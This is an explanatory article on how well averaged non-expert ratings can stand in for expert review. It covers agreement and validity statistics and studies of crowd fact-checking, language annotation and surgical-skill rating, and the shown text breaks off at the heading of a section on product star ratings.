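# Non-expert judgments of quality: how reliable they are, and how far weighted crowds can replace expert review

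## What it means for a non-expert to judge quality

A non-expert rater, or lay rater, judges items without the training or experience that specialists in the field have. Lay raters may be asked to stand in for specialists in assessing the accuracy of a news story, a surgeon's technique on video or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. In expert review, one or more specialists judge an item with enough time and information to examine it. Platforms that moderate content and companies that train AI systems use lay raters. They usually combine several ratings of each item, hoping that the result comes close to an expert's verdict.

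Non-experts judge quality mainly because experts are scarce. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 papers publicly as submissions for 2027. The two previous editions drew about 800 each, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The programme committee has 99 members, so each would have about 17 papers to review even if every paper had only one reader. Some of the 1,665 may since have dropped out, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors uploaded no explanatory video by 16 November 2026. The machine learning conference ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reports that a journal turned a paper away without review because its reviewing capacity had not kept pace with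 submissions.

The shortage of expert reviewers extends beyond complexity theory, an unlikely field for lay review, to more ordinary work. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, specialists took over an hour on average to compare pieces of work from their own occupation. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post on data labelling from the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, describes how generalists did much of the labelling when ads were checked against Google's policies, because there were too few experts for the volume of ads.

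### Three kinds of quality

How researchers can tell whether a lay judgment is good depends on the criterion, the measure of true quality they check the ratings against.

Some items have a known answer, such as whether a sum is right or whether a photograph shows a particular person. Others have a later outcome, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, whether a forecast comes true, or how often a research paper is cited. The outcome may be a flawed measure (citations reflect attention as well as merit), but it does not depend on what the raters thought.

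A third group of items can be judged only by informed opinion. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied AI replies to messages about mental health problems. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, in the voice of imagined users. No laboratory test settles whether such a reply was good, because its effects unfold over months and the same words may help one person and harm another, so researchers can only ask clinicians what they think.

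A single task can mix these kinds. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), specialists appraised papers on microbes that may cause cancer. They disagreed completely on 7.7% of the multiple-choice items and 19.8% of the rating-scale items, most often when giving an overall score. Part of the difference between the two rates may come from the scales, since most partial disagreements were by only one level.

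### Agreement, validity and rater reliability

Agreement is how closely raters' judgments match, whether or not they are right. Validity is how closely ratings track the quality they are meant to measure. In research on crowd labelling, rater reliability is how closely one rater's judgments track true quality, for example the probability that the rater gives a correct label. Many statisticians instead use "reliability" to mean consistency, which is closer to agreement.

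The invented ratings below show why the difference matters. Six people judge four answers to factual questions. A, B and C treat length as a sign of quality, while D, E and F try to work out whether each answer is correct and sometimes make mistakes.

| Answer | True quality | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (long, wrong) | bad | good | good | good | bad | bad | good |
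| 2 (short, correct) | good | bad | bad | bad | good | bad | good |
| 3 (long, wrong) | bad | good | good | good | good | bad | bad |
| 4 (short, correct) | good | bad | bad | bad | good | good | good |

A, B and C give the same four answers, all of them wrong. D, E and F make one mistake each, and any two of them agree on only half the answers, yet their majority verdict is right all four times. Agreement between judges therefore doesn't show that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) make the same point in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* with the example of a conference whose committees accept papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but wrong.

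A milder version turned up in the advertising work, where Unofficial Google Data Science compared two groups of generalists with a group of experts. The generalists using older labelling tools agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they flagged too many ads. The generalists using newer tools agreed with one another less than the first group did, but their labels matched the experts' better.

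### The statistics

Correlation measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. It ignores overall strictness, so a rater who marks every essay two points too low still correlates perfectly with the true marks. Cortes and Lawrence used it to compare reviewers' scores at the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, with the papers' citations seven years later. They took the logarithm of the citation counts so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. The correlation was 0.05 among 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. The accepted papers had all scored well, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation, so the 0.05 probably understates how well reviewers' scores can predict citations.

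For labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one label is common. Unofficial Google Data Science imagines two people who never look at the pictures in front of them. Each rolls a die and says "guitar" on a six. They agree 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa takes out this luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

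p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, an automatic grader and human specialists gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 96.2% of the time. The agreement expected by chance was 57.6%, so kappa is (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or about 0.91. For D and E in the table above, kappa is only 0.2. Two related measures, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation, extend the idea to several raters and to numerical scales. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items, rather than from differences in raters' strictness or from random noise.

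Kappa tends to fall when the condition is very rare or very common, even if the observers make errors at the same rates as before, as Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. They prefer to estimate the errors directly where possible, which can be done with sensitivity (the share of truly bad items that a rater catches) and specificity (the share of good items that the rater lets through). Raw agreement can hide large differences in sensitivity. In a constructed example from *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a judge checking AI-written medical notes agrees with the clinicians on 90% of them but misses five unsafe ones. The judge's sensitivity is 90% if fifty notes are unsafe, but zero if only those five are.

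The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well scores from a rater or a model separate items whose true label is yes or no, such as good and bad. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) distinguished accepted from rejected ICLR papers with an AUC of 0.933, using the average and spread of the reviewers' scores and the year. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to predict from the text of a medical case whether doctors would disagree about it, and got an AUC of 0.485, no better than chance.

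### Experts as an imperfect criterion

Where there is no answer key, researchers usually check lay ratings against a panel of experts. The clearest evidence on how consistent such panels are comes from NeurIPS, which twice sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of these were close calls, and the overall disagreement rate drops to 16% if decisions that the chairs had marked as open to change count as agreement. Huang estimates from public scores that a second committee would have reversed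 20 to 25% of ICLR decisions between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend.

Comparing two items is not much easier. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), two reviewers comparing the same pair of papers agreed 61% of the time. The specialists in *GDPval* agreed on 71% of comparisons. The human raters in *MKA* agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, but they were applying narrow pass-or-fail criteria. Agreement seems to depend a lot on how far the question has been broken down before the expert sees it.

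Doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench, a collection of AI answers to health questions. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the doctors agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones, though some of this pattern is built in, because the measure of quality came partly from the same ratings. Differences in the doctors' general strictness explained just 2.4% of the variation in their labels. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies and agreed poorly, with intraclass correlations from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and their differences went in consistent directions. In interviews, each described a coherent approach to clinical work that conflicted with the others'. Three people are a small sample, but if the finding holds more widely, averaging such ratings produces a compromise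 that none of the experts would defend.

Treating an expert as infallible distorts a study's results. Walter and Irwig warn that a study that assumes a senior clinician makes no errors will misjudge everyone else's error rates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes an audit of urology consultations in which an AI auditor's measured accuracy depended on which of three urologists served as the reference. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) reports the same problem in diagnosis and proposes comparing an AI system with the whole range of expert opinions.

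Noise in expert ratings also limits how closely even an ideal crowd can correlate with them. The correlation between ratings from two groups equals the correlation between their underlying consensus scores, multiplied by the square root of each group's intraclass correlation. Imagine a lay crowd so large that its average has no noise and matches the experts' consensus exactly. Its average would still correlate at only √0.25, or 0.5, with the ratings of one expert from a group with an intraclass correlation of 0.25. Researchers can correct for this noise by dividing the observed correlation by those square roots, but this doesn't correct errors that the experts share.

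People who build reference labels ask senior experts to settle disputes. *NewsBench* (2026) did so for claims in news reports, where specialists' agreement on whether the evidence supported a claim had an alpha of only 0.39. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) goes further by putting the question to a larger group when experts disagree at a deep level, which it calls "reasonable pluralism". Both procedures produce a usable label, but they don't turn an opinion into a fact.

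### Four meanings of "stand in for"

A claim that lay raters can replace experts may refer to any of four jobs, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

The most demanding use of non-expert judgments is to replace the expert on each item, because every verdict has to be right. Estimating an average over many items is much less demanding, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 100 of 1,000 advertisements break the rules, and lay raters flag 100, of which only 50 are real violations. Their estimate of the violation rate is exactly right, even though half of the advertisements they flagged follow the rules.

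Ranking requires only that raters put items in the correct order, so correlation and AUC are the natural measures. Raters who are uniformly too harsh can rank items perfectly and still get the average badly wrong. The last use of lay ratings is to choose which items experts see. Sensitivity matters most for this, because false alarms take up some expert time, while a bad item that lay raters pass may never reach an expert. A crowd that isn't accurate enough to make final judgments could still be useful for choosing these items.

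### The argument for substitution

The case for relying on lay raters, in its full form, rests on five premises.

1. **Lay ratings carry information about quality.** A typical lay rater does better than guessing when checked against a sound criterion. Studies of fact-checking by ordinary readers are among the tests of this.
2. **Averaging removes the raters' errors.** Aggregation is any rule that turns several ratings of an item into one judgment. Under equal weighting, by majority vote or plain average, every rater counts the same. This works to the extent that raters err in different ways. It fails for a shared error, a mistake that many raters make together, as A, B and C did over length. Adding more raters like them would change nothing.
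3. **Statistical learning can infer each rater's reliability.** The inference uses the pattern of ratings, without an answer key. Walter and Irwig show that three observers are enough in principle, if their errors are independent once the true state of the item is fixed.
4. **Weighting by reliability improves the result.** Reliability weighting gives more influence to raters whom the model estimates to be more reliable. It has to beat equal weighting by enough to repay the trouble.
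5. **The result still holds when AI models are trained on it.** Developers use human preferences to train a reward model, which predicts the output that raters would prefer, and then use its scores to train an AI system. The premise is that the system improves by the criterion as well as in the raters' eyes.

The premises can fail separately. If lay errors cancel well enough, a plain average is sufficient without identifying the good raters. But when many raters make the same errors, a model that infers reliability from agreement may give those raters the most weight.

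## Studies in which averaged lay ratings match experts

Research on language annotation and fact-checking strongly supports the first premise, that lay ratings carry information about quality. In both fields, researchers have had experts and many lay raters judge the same items. The average of a handful of lay ratings usually comes close to one expert's rating, though how close depends a good deal on how the researchers score the expert.

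### Labelling language

Language-processing programs learn from labelled text, and experts used to do most of the labelling. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) instead tried anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They picked five tasks that already had expert labels and collected ten lay labels for every item. All 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

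The most informative task was rating the emotions in 100 news headlines, with each emotion rated from 0 to 100. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. The researchers scored each expert by how well their ratings correlated with the average of the other five. They also scored lay raters against averages of five experts, so both groups had the same kind of target.

| Emotion | One expert | One lay rater | Ten lay raters, averaged | Smallest crowd to beat one expert |
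|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | none up to 10 |
| Average of the six | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 4 |

On average, it took four lay raters to match one expert, but the number varied a lot between emotions, partly because the experts agreed with each other more on some emotions than on others. The crowd fell short of the expert on fear because the experts agreed unusually well about it; a single lay rater was no worse at rating fear than at rating emotions in general. On surprise, the experts hardly agreed, so the crowd beat the expert with a correlation of only 0.50.

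The crowd also did well on the other tasks. For textual entailment, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, as "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". The majority vote of ten workers matched the reference label 89.7% of the time, close to but below the 91% and 96% agreement among experts on different parts of the collection. Workers put pairs of events in the right order 94% of the time, but nobody had measured how well experts agree on this simplified version of the task. For the similarity of word pairs, the crowd's average correlated at 0.952 with published scores, against 0.958 in an earlier study with ten subjects. Experts probably know little about the similarity of "boy" and "lad" that other fluent speakers don't.

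In the fifth task, workers read passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their majority vote differed from the expert label on one of the 177 passages, which was about the Egyptian president's visit to Libya. The expert label wrongly classified him as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers had voted against it. Errors like this in a reference label normally count against the crowd. But the task was easy, and the best automatic system already scored 98%.

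Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and learnable, and they limited the answers to multiple choice or a number within a range. Most of the tasks call on skills that any fluent reader has. The results are good evidence that experts are often unnecessary for this kind of work, but much weaker evidence about work that needs specialist knowledge, such as judging a surgeon's technique from a video.

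Snow and colleagues improved the crowd's labels further by weighting the workers. On items with expert labels, they counted how often each worker said yes when the right answer was yes and how often when it was no, and they gave more weight to workers whose answers better distinguished the two cases. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points on entailment and 3.4 on the order of events. A similar correction to the emotion ratings raised correlations by only 0.6%. They describe the method as needing a small amount of expert labelling, but they tested it by 20-fold cross-validation, in which expert labels on 95% of the items help to correct the other 5%, so the reported gains apply when expert labels are plentiful.

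They also used the emotion ratings to train a simple program that scored new headlines by the words in them. On five of seven scales (the six emotions plus an overall positive-to-negative rating), one lay rating per headline trained the program better than a single expert's ratings did. Snow and colleagues suggest this was because each set of lay ratings came from several people, so no one person's bias affected the whole set. Both versions performed poorly, with average correlations with the remaining experts' ratings of 0.14 for the lay-trained version and 0.12 for the expert-trained one.

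### Judging whether news is accurate

News is a harder test, because a person can read fluently and still be unable to tell whether a reported event took place. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study. Facebook gave the researchers 796 articles that its systems had selected because they covered civic or health topics, looked likely to mislead, or were spreading widely. The researchers dropped 299 whose headline and opening sentence made no factual claim, along with 34 dead links, and drew 207 at random from the rest.

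Three freelance fact-checkers read each article in full and researched it online. The 1,128 laypeople, all Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, saw only the headline and opening sentence, though half also saw the publisher's web address. Each layperson judged 20 articles, spending an average of 36 seconds per article. Both groups rated the articles on seven scales, including accuracy, trustworthiness and lack of bias, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings into one score.

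The three fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When the fact-checkers sorted articles into categories such as "true", "misleading" and "false", all three chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%.

Allen and colleagues tested the effect of crowd size by repeatedly drawing random crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and correlating each crowd's average score with the average of the three fact-checkers. With eight raters who knew the publisher, the correlation was 0.58, which was not significantly below 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 0.65, so a real shortfall was quite possible. With 22 raters the correlation was 0.66, significantly above 0.62. Raters who did not know the publisher did slightly worse, and it took 12 of them to reach a correlation not significantly below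 0.62.

The researchers also tested whether the crowd's scores could separate articles that most fact-checkers had called true from the rest. With 26 raters who knew the publisher, the area under the curve was 0.86. It was 0.90 to 0.92 for the 102 articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 0.74 to 0.78 for the 105 on which they disagreed. The crowd did worse on articles that divided the experts, but part of the drop must arise because a two-to-one vote is a less reliable indicator of the truth than a unanimous one.

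These figures are more encouraging for ranking articles than for judging each one true or false. When Allen and colleagues used the best cut-off they could find for calling an article true, a crowd of 26 correctly classified 82.6% of the articles on which fact-checkers were unanimous, which were the clearest cases. The researchers recommend using the scores to move articles further down a news feed the more doubtful they appear, which avoids a sharp line between true and false.

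Facebook had an interest in the result and could have supplied easy articles, and Allen and colleagues could not audit the selection. They ran the same analysis on an older set of headlines chosen by researchers, and the crowd did substantially better on those, so Facebook's articles were at least harder than the usual test material. Their decision to drop articles without a factual claim up front probably matters more. It removed well over a third of what Facebook had sent, and a crowd that reads only headlines cannot catch an article whose falsehoods are further down.

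### A fair benchmark

The comparison of 0.66 with 0.62 is biased in the crowd's favour. The 0.66 is the crowd's correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, while the 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another. Any one person's ratings contain quirks and mistakes that nobody else could predict. Averaging three people's ratings removes some of them, which makes the average easier to match.

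The size of the advantage follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the experts on a panel spread their ratings about equally widely. Then

R = c / √((1 + (m − 1)r) / m)

where c is a rater's average correlation with one expert, r is the average correlation between experts, m is the number of experts on the panel, and R is the rater's correlation with the panel's average. The quantity under the outer square root is the variance of the panel's average when each expert's own variance is 1. It shrinks as the experts' individual errors cancel, and R rises.

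A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as well as they agree among themselves would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. Both c and r are 0.62 and m is 3, so the square root is √(2.24 / 3), or 0.864, and R is 0.62 / 0.864. The crowd's correlation with the average is a little lower, at 0.66. Its implied correlation with one fact-checker is 0.66 × 0.864, or about 0.57, which is also a little lower than the 0.62 between two fact-checkers.

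Measurements support this. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues had four journalists rate Allen's articles and others. Ratings from pairs of journalists correlated at 0.65. Given that value, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.74 between one journalist and the average of the other three, and the measured correlation was 0.73. Allen and colleagues had also scored their crowds against single fact-checkers in a supplementary figure. According to Resnick and colleagues, that figure shows that even the average of fifty lay raters did slightly worse than a single fact-checker.

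The benchmark also rests on only three fact-checkers. Their pairwise correlations averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, so two of them must have agreed closely, at 0.81, while the third agreed with each of them at about 0.53. With a different third fact-checker, the benchmark might have been considerably higher. The four journalists' ratings of the same articles correlated at 0.67, which suggests that 0.62 was somewhat low but not extremely so.

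The unequal targets also affect the study's conclusion that crowds do particularly well on political news. The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers as much on political articles as on others, but the fact-checkers agreed less among themselves about politics (0.56, against 0.69 for the rest). The fair benchmark is therefore about 0.67 for political articles and 0.77 for the others, and the crowd looks better on politics because the benchmark is lower there.

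The headline-emotion study doesn't have this problem, because Snow and colleagues scored experts and crowds against the same averages. By the formula, two experts averaged together would have scored roughly 0.68, so ten lay raters, at 0.67, did about as well as two experts.

The news result is still impressive, because people who glanced at a headline for half a minute came, on average, within a few hundredths of a professional who had researched the whole article. But it is more accurate to say that they did slightly worse than one fact-checker than to say that they matched fact-checkers.

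### Choosing better raters, and the cost

Allen and colleagues found that laypeople agreed more with the fact-checkers if they were Democrats, knew more about politics, or did well on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of thinking a problem through before trusting a first intuition. A natural next step is to keep only the better half of the raters.

Selecting better raters made no significant difference on any of the three traits in crowds of 26, but it roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. Both results make sense if weaker raters are mostly noisier, because noise matters in a crowd of eight but largely averages out in a crowd of 26. The gap that remains at 26 would then come from mistakes that good and bad raters share and from noise in the fact-checkers' ratings. If so, selection saves money but doesn't improve the agreement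 a large crowd can reach. With only 207 articles, however, the study could easily have missed a small improvement.

Another difficulty with selecting raters by party is that it is unclear whether Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more because they judged better or because they shared the fact-checkers' leanings. Resnick and colleagues saw the same pattern with liberal and conservative raters and concluded that they could not separate the two explanations with their data.

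Allen and colleagues estimate a cost of about $0.90 per article, assuming ten ratings and pay of 15 cents a minute. At the same rate, the crowd of 22 that reached 0.66 would cost about $2. Using selected raters would lower the cost, not counting the expense of testing people and turning half of them away.

### Letting raters look for evidence

Unlike professional fact-checkers, Allen's laypeople didn't search for outside evidence. Resnick and colleagues tested how much this matters with 368 articles, some from Allen's collection and some from a study of recent news. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of three procedures. One group only read the article. Another also searched the web and submitted the best evidence they found. A third reviewed links the searchers had found. Each article got 54 ratings under each procedure, split evenly between liberals, moderates and conservatives.

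This time the researchers used a fair benchmark, scoring both crowds and panels of journalists by how well their average ratings correlated with those of one journalist outside the panel.

| Procedure | Lay raters needed to match one journalist | Two journalists | Three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 8 | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| Search for evidence | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Review links that others found | 4 | 14 | more than 54 |

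A crowd that had only read the articles could beat one journalist but never two. Sixteen people who had each done their own search matched three journalists. How much information each rater had mattered more than the number of raters, since 54 people who had only read the articles did worse than eight who had searched.

Members of the group that reviewed links agreed with one another more than the searchers did, and a single member did about as well as a single searcher. But in crowds of five or more, their average was worse than the searchers' average. Resnick and colleagues suspect that looking at the same few links led people to make the same mistakes.

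The figure of 16 warrants caution. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 53, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty from using only four journalists. The searchers may also have been more diligent to begin with, since only 28% of the people assigned to search got through the qualifying stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read. And the articles were weeks or months old when people rated them, so searchers may have been passing on expert work they found in later reporting or even a professional fact-check.

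Searching also costs more. At a dollar a rating, a crowd that matched one journalist cost $4 per article, and a crowd that matched three cost $16. Resnick and colleagues doubt that a platform could sustain prices of about $4 per article even if it sent only a tiny fraction of its posts to human raters. They see more promise in using such crowds as citizen juries, which could hear appeals or check how well a platform's other methods are working.

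### Fresh news and specialist subjects

The main contrary result comes from a New York University team, whose work is described in *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021). Each day the team took the most popular new articles from low-quality news sites and sent them at once to professional fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans. Everyone read the full article and answered within 72 hours of publication. The team collected 12,883 lay judgments of 135 articles and counted a verdict as correct if it matched the fact-checkers' most common answer.

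The crowd's most common answer was right less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker agreed with other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Restricting the crowd to people with high political knowledge raised its score only to 64%, which fits Allen's finding that selecting raters does little to improve large crowds. The best machine-learning methods for combining the answers reached 68%, just under the 69.4% benchmark for the articles used in that test.

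Some of the conflict with Allen's study disappears when the two crowds are judged against similar benchmarks, because neither then matches a single professional. Chance may explain some of the rest, since Resnick and colleagues calculate that a percentage based on 135 articles has a margin of error of about eight points.

They also had their own workers rate 98 of the New York team's articles some weeks or months after publication. It took about 17 workers who only read the articles to match one journalist. Four searchers were enough to do so, and 19 could match three journalists. The journalists correlated at only 0.47 on this material, which made them easier to match, but the crowd clearly had some ability to judge articles from dubious sites. The age of the articles is therefore a plausible explanation for the poorer result. Lay raters may find little evidence within three days of publication.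 This is a serious limitation for platforms, because most of a false story's spread often happens in those three days.

Subject matter can also limit how well crowds match experts. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) cites an experiment that compared ratings of the credibility of 50 climate articles with those of a panel of three scientists. Ratings from panels of up to 25 lay workers correlated less well with the scientists' ratings than those from a panel of three journalists. The journalists were not climate scientists, but they apparently had some relevant skill that averaging lay ratings could not supply.

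Later work has been broadly favourable but has not settled the question. *In Crowd Veritas*, a doctoral thesis by Soprano (2023), analysed thousands of lay judgments of truthfulness and found that they often agree with expert judgments, and that their quality depends on timing and on the workers' experience. David Rand, one of Allen's co-authors, told MIT Sloan that crowd systems such as Community Notes, which lets users of X add context to posts, should ideally complement professional fact-checkers rather than replace them.

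### Predicting which studies replicate

All the fact-checking studies use expert opinion as the criterion, so a crowd could score well by sharing the experts' prejudices. Predictions about whether a scientific finding will replicate avoid this problem because they can be checked against what happens when other researchers repeat the study, though a replication can fail by chance.

*Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) reports that 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, slightly better than chance. They seem to have relied on plausibility, which was a reasonable guide. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes the researchers as concluding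 that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. But relying on plausibility would also lead people to reject surprising findings that are true.

Accuracy rose from 59% to 67% when the researchers told people how strong the original evidence was. As with the news articles, better information helped the individual rater. Both results are still modest, at about 16 and 18 of the 27 findings.

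## Studies in which lay ratings miss what experts see

The lay raters in the annotation and news studies mostly judged sentences and headlines, which people read every day. Lay ratings do much worse on surgical technique, consumer products and university teaching, among other things. These cases most challenge the premise that lay ratings carry information about quality, and comparing them with the successes helps explain when a crowd can replace an expert.

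### Surgery on simulators and on patients

Surgeons improve partly through feedback from experienced colleagues who watch them operate, live or on video, and score their technique. These colleagues have little time, so researchers have tried asking lay people online to score the videos. In early studies of simple exercises, such as moving pegs with keyhole instruments, crowds agreed moderately or well with surgeons and reliably picked out the best and worst performers. Wan, Peven and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill*, describe later evidence as less favourable.

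The early studies may have made the lay raters' job too easy. Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023), in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, point out that those studies often compared beginners with accomplished surgeons, a difference that almost anyone might notice. Olsen's team chose a harder task, robot-assisted prostate removal on a virtual reality simulator. Five of their surgeons were trainees who had never operated with a robot, five were experienced robotic surgeons new to this operation, and five performed it regularly. The researchers took a five-minute video of each surgeon performing each of three parts of the operation. A panel of 149 Danish volunteers gave 1,490 ratings of these 45 videos, and two experienced prostate surgeons rated every video.

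The two surgeons' scores distinguished the trainees from the most experienced group, but did not distinguish either group from the one in between. Only one of nine comparisons between pairs of groups on the lay scores was significant, which could easily be luck. When asked whether they would trust the doctor in the video to operate on them, the volunteers said yes for 49% of the trainees' videos and 52% of the most experienced surgeons' videos.

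The comparison was a little unfair to the lay raters. Olsen and colleagues tested the surgeons' scores summed over the three parts, but tested the lay scores one part at a time because they were so unstable. The published lay averages add up to 47.5 for the trainees, 48.3 for the middle group and 51.7 for the most experienced, which is the right order. Three groups would fall into that order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that lay raters can tell skill levels apart. But with only five surgeons in each group, the study could have missed a modest ability to do so.

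Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, studied recordings of operations on patients rather than simulator exercises. The eight recordings showed keyhole surgery to remove a cancerous oesophagus, and each lasted about three and a half hours. The researchers cut 64 clips of up to ten minutes, one from each of eight phases of each operation. More than 30 Mechanical Turk workers and two specialist surgeons scored every clip from 4 to 20 on a general scale covering depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency and handling of tissue. The specialists also watched the full recordings and scored them with a detailed checklist designed for this operation. The crowd finished in under two days, while the specialists took three and a half months to complete both sets of ratings.

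Both groups gave the clips the same average score, 14.34, but they hardly agreed on which clips were better. The intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.50.

| Clip scores on the general scale | Crowd | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest clip | 12.84 to 15.63 | 7.50 to 19.50 |
| Correlation with the detailed checklist, 8 operations | 0.19 (−0.59 to 0.79) | 0.76 (0.12 to 0.95) |
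| Correlation with the detailed checklist, 64 phases | 0.02 (−0.23 to 0.26) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.63) |
| Correlation with blood loss, 8 operations | −0.39 (−0.88 to 0.52) | −0.81 (−0.97 to −0.14) |

The crowd's scores are close together partly because an average of thirty ratings is less noisy than an average of two. But averaging wouldn't have removed differences that the workers could see, so the workers apparently saw few.

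The study covered only eight operations, and the intervals for the whole-operation correlations overlap so widely that they are weak evidence of a difference between the groups. The comparison across 64 phases is stronger evidence because its two intervals barely touch, although phases of the same operation are not fully independent. The specialists also had an advantage on the checklist, because the same two people filled in both forms for an operation and a good or bad impression could carry over from one to the other. Blood loss is a better check because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The specialists' scores also correlated better with blood loss, though the specialists may have marked surgeons down for bleeding they could see in the clips. Neither group's scores correlated with the surgical team's experience.

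In an earlier study by Ghani and colleagues, crowds did identify differences in skill in real prostate operations. Olsen and colleagues suggest that the expert raters in that study, who had no standard training in scoring videos, were closer to laypeople than their own experts were. That is possible, but it also means that a crowd's apparent failure can depend on how researchers prepare the experts.

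### Climate articles, and the question of which experts

Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment with 50 climate articles described in the previous section and reported it in *Investigating “Who” in the Crowdsourcing of News Credibility*. They recruited one crowd of 49 journalism and media students, another of 26 freelancers from the site Upwork, and two panels of three experts each. One panel consisted of scientists with doctorates in climate-related fields, the other of journalists with at least seven years' experience. Everyone rated each article's credibility on a scale from 1 to 5.

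With 15 raters, each crowd's average rating correlated at about 0.85 with the journalists' average but only about 0.7 with the scientists'. Increasing the number of raters to 25 made no difference. The journalists' ratings correlated at 0.77 with the scientists', so the crowds were only a little worse than the journalists at predicting the scientists' ratings, and neither group predicted them very well.

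Noise in the scientists' ratings doesn't explain the gap. The scientists agreed with one another almost as well as the journalists did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the scientists and 0.83 for the journalists). Correcting for noise by the method described earlier gives correlations of roughly 0.91 with the journalists and 0.77 with the scientists, so the gap stays about as wide.

A likelier reason is that journalists and ordinary readers look at many of the same things. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite research in which an article's emotional tone and use of reputable sources helped to predict experts' judgments of credibility. Readers can notice both without knowing any science, but a climate scientist can also tell when a calm, well-sourced article gets the science wrong. The scientists gave lower average ratings than the journalists (3.21 against 3.60), which is consistent with this explanation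 but doesn't prove it.

The crowd would have looked excellent if compared only with the journalists, but mediocre if compared only with the scientists. Which panel is the better standard depends on what the ratings are for. Journalists are reasonable judges of whether an article follows good reporting practice, but scientists are better judges of whether a claim about ocean temperatures is accurate. The fact-checkers in the study by Allen and colleagues were also generalists, so a crowd that matches them might still disagree with specialists in an article's subject. The journalist and scientist panels had only three people each and covered a single topic, though, so the gap between the crowd's agreement with each panel could easily differ elsewhere.

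### Star ratings and product tests

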